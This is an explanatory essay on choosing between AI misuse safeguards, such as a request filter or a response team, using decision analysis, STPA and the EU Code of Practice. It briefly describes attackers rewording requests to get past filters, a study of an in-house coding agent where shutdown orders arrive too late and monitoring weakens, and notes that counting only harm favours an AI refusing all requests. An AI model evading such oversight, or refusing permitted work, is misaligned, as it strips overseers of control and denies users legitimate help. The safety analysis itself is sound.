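Real research gives imperfect answers. Suppose the company pays testers to try to get past the filter, and their verdict on whether real attackers would adapt is right 80% of the time in either case. At even odds, the verdict is worth 6.5 units, about half as much as knowing for certain. A verdict that was right only 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a favourable one would leave *p* below 58% and the company would still hire the team.

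Waiting for the testers' verdict also allows more harm if the system runs unprotected in the meantime. In that case, judged by total harm over the first year, waiting is worthwhile only if the verdict arrives within about a month and a half. If the answer were certain, it would be worth waiting about two and a half months. The company might do better to hire the team at once and test the filter while the team is working, if it can afford to switch later.

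By this measure, learning the number of attacks would not help in choosing between the two safeguards, although a sensitivity analysis like the one in the containment study would rank that number as highly important.

### Choosing without a probability

If the company has no good basis for choosing a value of *p*, it can use minimax regret, which doesn't need one. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option in the same circumstances. If attackers adapt, the filter leaves 90 when the response team would have left 55, a regret of 35. If they don't, the team leaves 55 when the filter would have left 30, a regret of 25. Under this rule, the company picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the response team.

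The rule limits the worst mistake, but it ignores evidence about how likely each mistake is. A company using it that was 95% sure attackers wouldn't adapt would still hire the team, although the filter's expected harm would be only 33.

The choice can also depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose a supplier offers a specialised filter that leaves 10 units of harm if attackers don't adapt and is useless if they do.

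| | Harm if attackers don't adapt | Harm if they adapt | Largest regret at first | Largest regret with the new offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 30 | 90 | 35 | 35 |
| Response team | 55 | 55 | 25 | 45 |
| Specialised filter | 10 | 100 | – | 45 |

Under minimax regret, the company should now buy the ordinary filter, although neither the filter nor the team has changed. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs to justify the list of options as well as the harm figures.

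Robust decision making, a method from the American research organisation RAND, is meant for problems in which experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on the model. It tests options across many plausible models instead of finding the best option under one:

1. Analysts list the options and decide what counts as success.
2. They run every option through a large number of models, which differ in their inputs and, ideally, in their structure.
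3. They look for the conditions under which each option fails.
4. They change the options to deal with those failures, and test them again.

In the example, suppose the filter leaves 20 to 40 units of harm from attackers who don't adapt and 70 to 100 from those who do, while the response team leaves 45 to 65. Any share of the attackers may adapt. The filter is better in every model within these ranges if fewer than 8% of attackers adapt, and the team is better in every model if more than 90% do. If the share is between 8% and 90%, the ranking depends on the other inputs.

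That gap is too wide to settle the choice, but setting a goal may help. If the company must keep harm below 70, the response team meets that goal in every model. The filter can fail once half the attackers adapt, and it always fails if they all do.

The fourth step might lead the company to look for a cheaper version of each safeguard so that it can afford both. If both worked at full strength and neither interfered with the other, harm would be 16.5 without adaptation and 49.5 with it, which is better than either safeguard alone.

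Robust decision making still depends on which models the analyst chooses. If the filter performs better in 80% of them, it doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being better, because the analyst may have built more models of one kind than another.

### Running the options side by side

All these methods need an estimate of the gap between the options. Paired runs, which give both options the same random inputs, sharpen that estimate here as they did in the sandbox example. The reason lies in the variance of the difference between the filter's harm *F* and the response team's harm *R*:

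Var(F − R) = Var(F) + Var(R) − 2Cov(F, R)

The last term is zero if each option gets its own random inputs. With shared inputs it is usually positive, which makes the variance smaller.

Suppose harm without safeguards averages 100 a year with a standard deviation of 40, and attackers don't adapt. The filter leaves 30% of each year's harm and the team leaves 55%, so the standard deviations of the remaining harm are 12 and 22. If the analyst simulates separate years for each option, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(12² + 22²), or about 25. If the analyst simulates both options on the same years, the difference is always 25% of that year's harm, so its standard deviation is only 10. Separate runs would need about six times as many simulated years for an equally precise estimate.

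The program must use each random number for the same purpose under both options. Suppose it draws one number for every attack that gets through and another for the damage that attack does. Once the filter blocks an attack that the team would have faced, the two simulations use different numbers for later attacks, and much of the benefit disappears. Programmers can prevent this by giving each kind of event its own sequence of random numbers.

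Pairing does not reduce bias. After 100 paired years, the analyst would report that the filter is better by 25 units, give or take 2, but if real attackers adapt, the team is better by 35. The analyst would need to run the pairs both with and without adaptation to see that the choice depends on it.

### Price and lost usefulness

A comparison that counts only harm would favour an AI system that refuses every request, so the company also has to count what each safeguard costs and how much legitimate work it prevents.

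If the company is 70% sure that attackers won't adapt, the expected harm is 48 with the filter and 55 with the team. But the filter also costs the equivalent of 4 units and blocks harmless requests that the company values at 8, while the team costs 3 and blocks nothing. This brings the totals to 60 for the filter and 58 for the team, so the team is now the better choice. With these costs included, the chance of no adaptation must be 73% for the filter to match the team, instead of 58%.

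The figure of 8 for blocked requests is a value judgment, and the company may not be the right one to make it. The company loses revenue when the filter blocks a customer, while outsiders suffer most of the harm from malicious code, so it has a reason to set the figure too high. It can make the judgment easier to challenge by reporting harm, price and blocked requests separately. Readers can then work out that the team is the better choice only if the blocked requests count for more than 6 units.

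The absolute amount of harm also matters again once the safeguards have prices. If the original figure of 100 units of harm should have been 10, the filter would still reduce expected harm more than the team at p = 70%, but it would prevent only 5.2 units at a total cost of 12, so the company should not buy it.

### Whether to use numbers at all

Some critics think that nobody can supply a meaningful figure for certain AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make this case about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

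- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of events for extinction caused by AI.
- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has such a theory of technological progress and how governments will manage it.
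- **Personal judgment.** This leaves the forecaster's own opinion, and opinions differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. The upper quartile of the experts' estimates was at least 100 times the lower quartile of the forecasters'.

A forecaster's track record mostly reflects how well they predict ordinary events, so a good one doesn't show that their estimates for rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that they never give a figure below 1%. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under one common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

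They also argue, on political grounds, that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a guess expressed as a percentage is not one, even though it looks like a measurement. People don't agree on what such percentages mean. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling her 15% estimate of AI catastrophe optimistic.

These objections are weaker for most choices between safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies. Companies have also seen many attackers respond to many filters, so they can estimate *p* from past cases. The objections are much stronger if the 100 units represent a catastrophe that has never happened. The company could then still rank the filter and the team, but could not reliably tell whether either was worth its price.

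Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A response team that also helped victims of attacks planned without AI might qualify. Their approach resembles robust decision making but gives special weight to the low end of the range. A measure that is wasteful if the risk is negligible may be by far the best if the risk is high, so a fair test would include both possibilities.

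Supporters of quantification reply that the company makes a judgment about *p* even if it doesn't state a number. If it buys the filter to minimise expected harm, it is acting as if *p* were above 58%. Words can also hide a disagreement. Two managers may both say that attackers "probably" won't adapt, when one means 55% and the other 80%. If they state the figures, they will find that they favour different safeguards and can discuss why.

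Other people can also correct an explicit model. Readers can trace the containment study's ranking to a single disputable term only because the equations are public.

Touzet and colleagues add that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each combines probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the accident. They want the same combination for AI, with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. But they acknowledge that such guarantees are hard to give when even a system's developers don't fully understand how it works.

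The case for using numbers is strongest where later events will show whether they were wrong. If the company sets *p* at 80% and attackers soon get past three filters in a row, it has good reason to lower the figure. No similar events will correct an estimate of extinction risk, so publishing one reveals disagreement but does little to resolve it.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Another criticism is that the model may have the wrong form. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) argues that chain-of-events models suit accidents in which parts fail, but miss accidents in which every part works and the parts are dangerous in combination.

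One example is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. The computer had just added catalyst and was only beginning to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and, as programmed, held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

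More reliable parts would not have prevented this accident, because no part failed. Extra parts can even add problems. NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could compensate for errors in the other. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions.

Leveson also argues that organisations drift towards accidents. Before the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, managers under pressure to save money had shut down refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff. Leveson thinks that if the mistake that set off the disaster hadn't happened, another would have set it off. Someone using an event chain built around that mistake would greatly overestimate the value of a safeguard that prevented it.

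Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, describes a method called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe interactions as well as failed parts. In outline, analysts:

1. list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them;
2. draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each controller gets back;
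3. ask of every command whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it in the wrong circumstances, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long;
4. work out how each of these could happen, including when every part works as designed, and set requirements to prevent it.

In the company's case, this might reveal a problem with using both safeguards. Suppose the filter alerts the response team to every request it blocks, and the team handles alerts in the order they arrive. Each safeguard does what its designers intended, but the team has to work through many alerts about attacks that have already failed before it reaches the ones that got through. Harm with both safeguards would then be higher than the 49.5 calculated by assuming they don't interfere with each other.

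### A stop command that comes too late

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They used public documents to describe a typical developer. Their diagram has three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the agent itself, which changes the company's code.

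One of the dangerous commands they found is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has done harm. This can happen because the warning reaches the safety staff late, or because the staff recognise the danger but company procedure delays the order. In both cases the monitor, the staff and the off switch may all work. An event chain can include such a delay, but only if the analyst has thought of it.

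Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. In the first, they compared developers' published safety policies with what a complete control system would need. The policies named someone who could expand an agent's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it. In the second, they studied how normal work can weaken safeguards. For example, the same staff may set the rules for permissions, code review and monitoring. If they relax all three to save time, the safeguards weaken together. A simulation with fixed inputs would miss this common-cause failure, which develops over months.

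The researchers chose not to rank the hazards or estimate their probabilities because there is no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of what models tend to do are immature. They think estimates based on public information would look better founded than they are. They haven't confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice, and they acknowledge that other analysts might have produced a different list. Some of the scenarios came from language models, which may have influenced what the researchers considered.

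The same method can be applied to the analyst's own tools. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses STPA on software in which a language model helps with hazard analysis. The hazards it lists include the software's rules changing between runs and a report going out by email with known errors still in it. Either could make a comparison of two safeguards wrong even if the model of the attackers is correct.

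A list of hazards can improve the simulation, but it isn't enough to decide which safeguard the company should buy, since both the filter and the team will have some. If STPA shows that slow approvals would hold up the response team, the analyst can add the delay and run the comparison again. Suppose the team then leaves 80 units of harm instead of 55. The break-even point falls from 58% to 17%, and the filter becomes the better choice at even odds. Leveson's criticism is therefore a good reason to analyse the interactions before running a simulation, but not a reason to avoid simulation, because a model can include delays and feedback once somebody has identified them.

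### What the European Union's Code asks for

Developers of the most capable AI models have agreed to do some of this analysis under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. The Code's safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks", large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as help with chemical weapons or loss of control.

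| Subject | What signatories agree to do |
|---|---|
| Testing the model | Use state-of-the-art methods, with simulations as one example among several |
| Risk modelling | Use state-of-the-art methods to set out the pathways by which a risk could lead to harm |
| Risk estimates | Estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers, in words or in a mixture |
| Deciding whether risk is acceptable | Include a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that someone gets round the safeguards |
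| Testing safeguards | Consider whether they work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change |
| Reporting | Explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, and give the results of the risk modelling |

Signatories also report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A break-even analysis would be a good way to meet this requirement. A developer that had chosen the filter could report that its choice is justified only if there is at least a 58% chance that attackers won't adapt.

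The Code doesn't require anything so precise. A developer may describe a risk as "moderate", which doesn't show whether *p* is above 58%. In its reports, the developer must compare the risk from the model at its full capability to the risk with safeguards in place, but it doesn't have to compare one safeguard with another. The Code also has no rule for choosing between safeguards, although it encourages targeted ones that preserve useful abilities, such as biomedical research.

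Its requirements for tests are more demanding. Evaluations should have "external validity", meaning their results are a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. For a simulation of the filter, the developer should record that the simulated attackers never reword their requests.

These commitments don't reach most companies that use AI. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the rules on systemic risk, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that builds a product on another company's model would generally have to decide for itself how to compare its safeguards.

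Developers that sign the Code agree to keep monitoring a model while it is on the market, rather than rely only on forecasts made before release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office explained to signatories how data on real use can add to tests made before release. In the company's case, such data could show, while there was still time to hire the response team, that attackers had begun to reword their requests.
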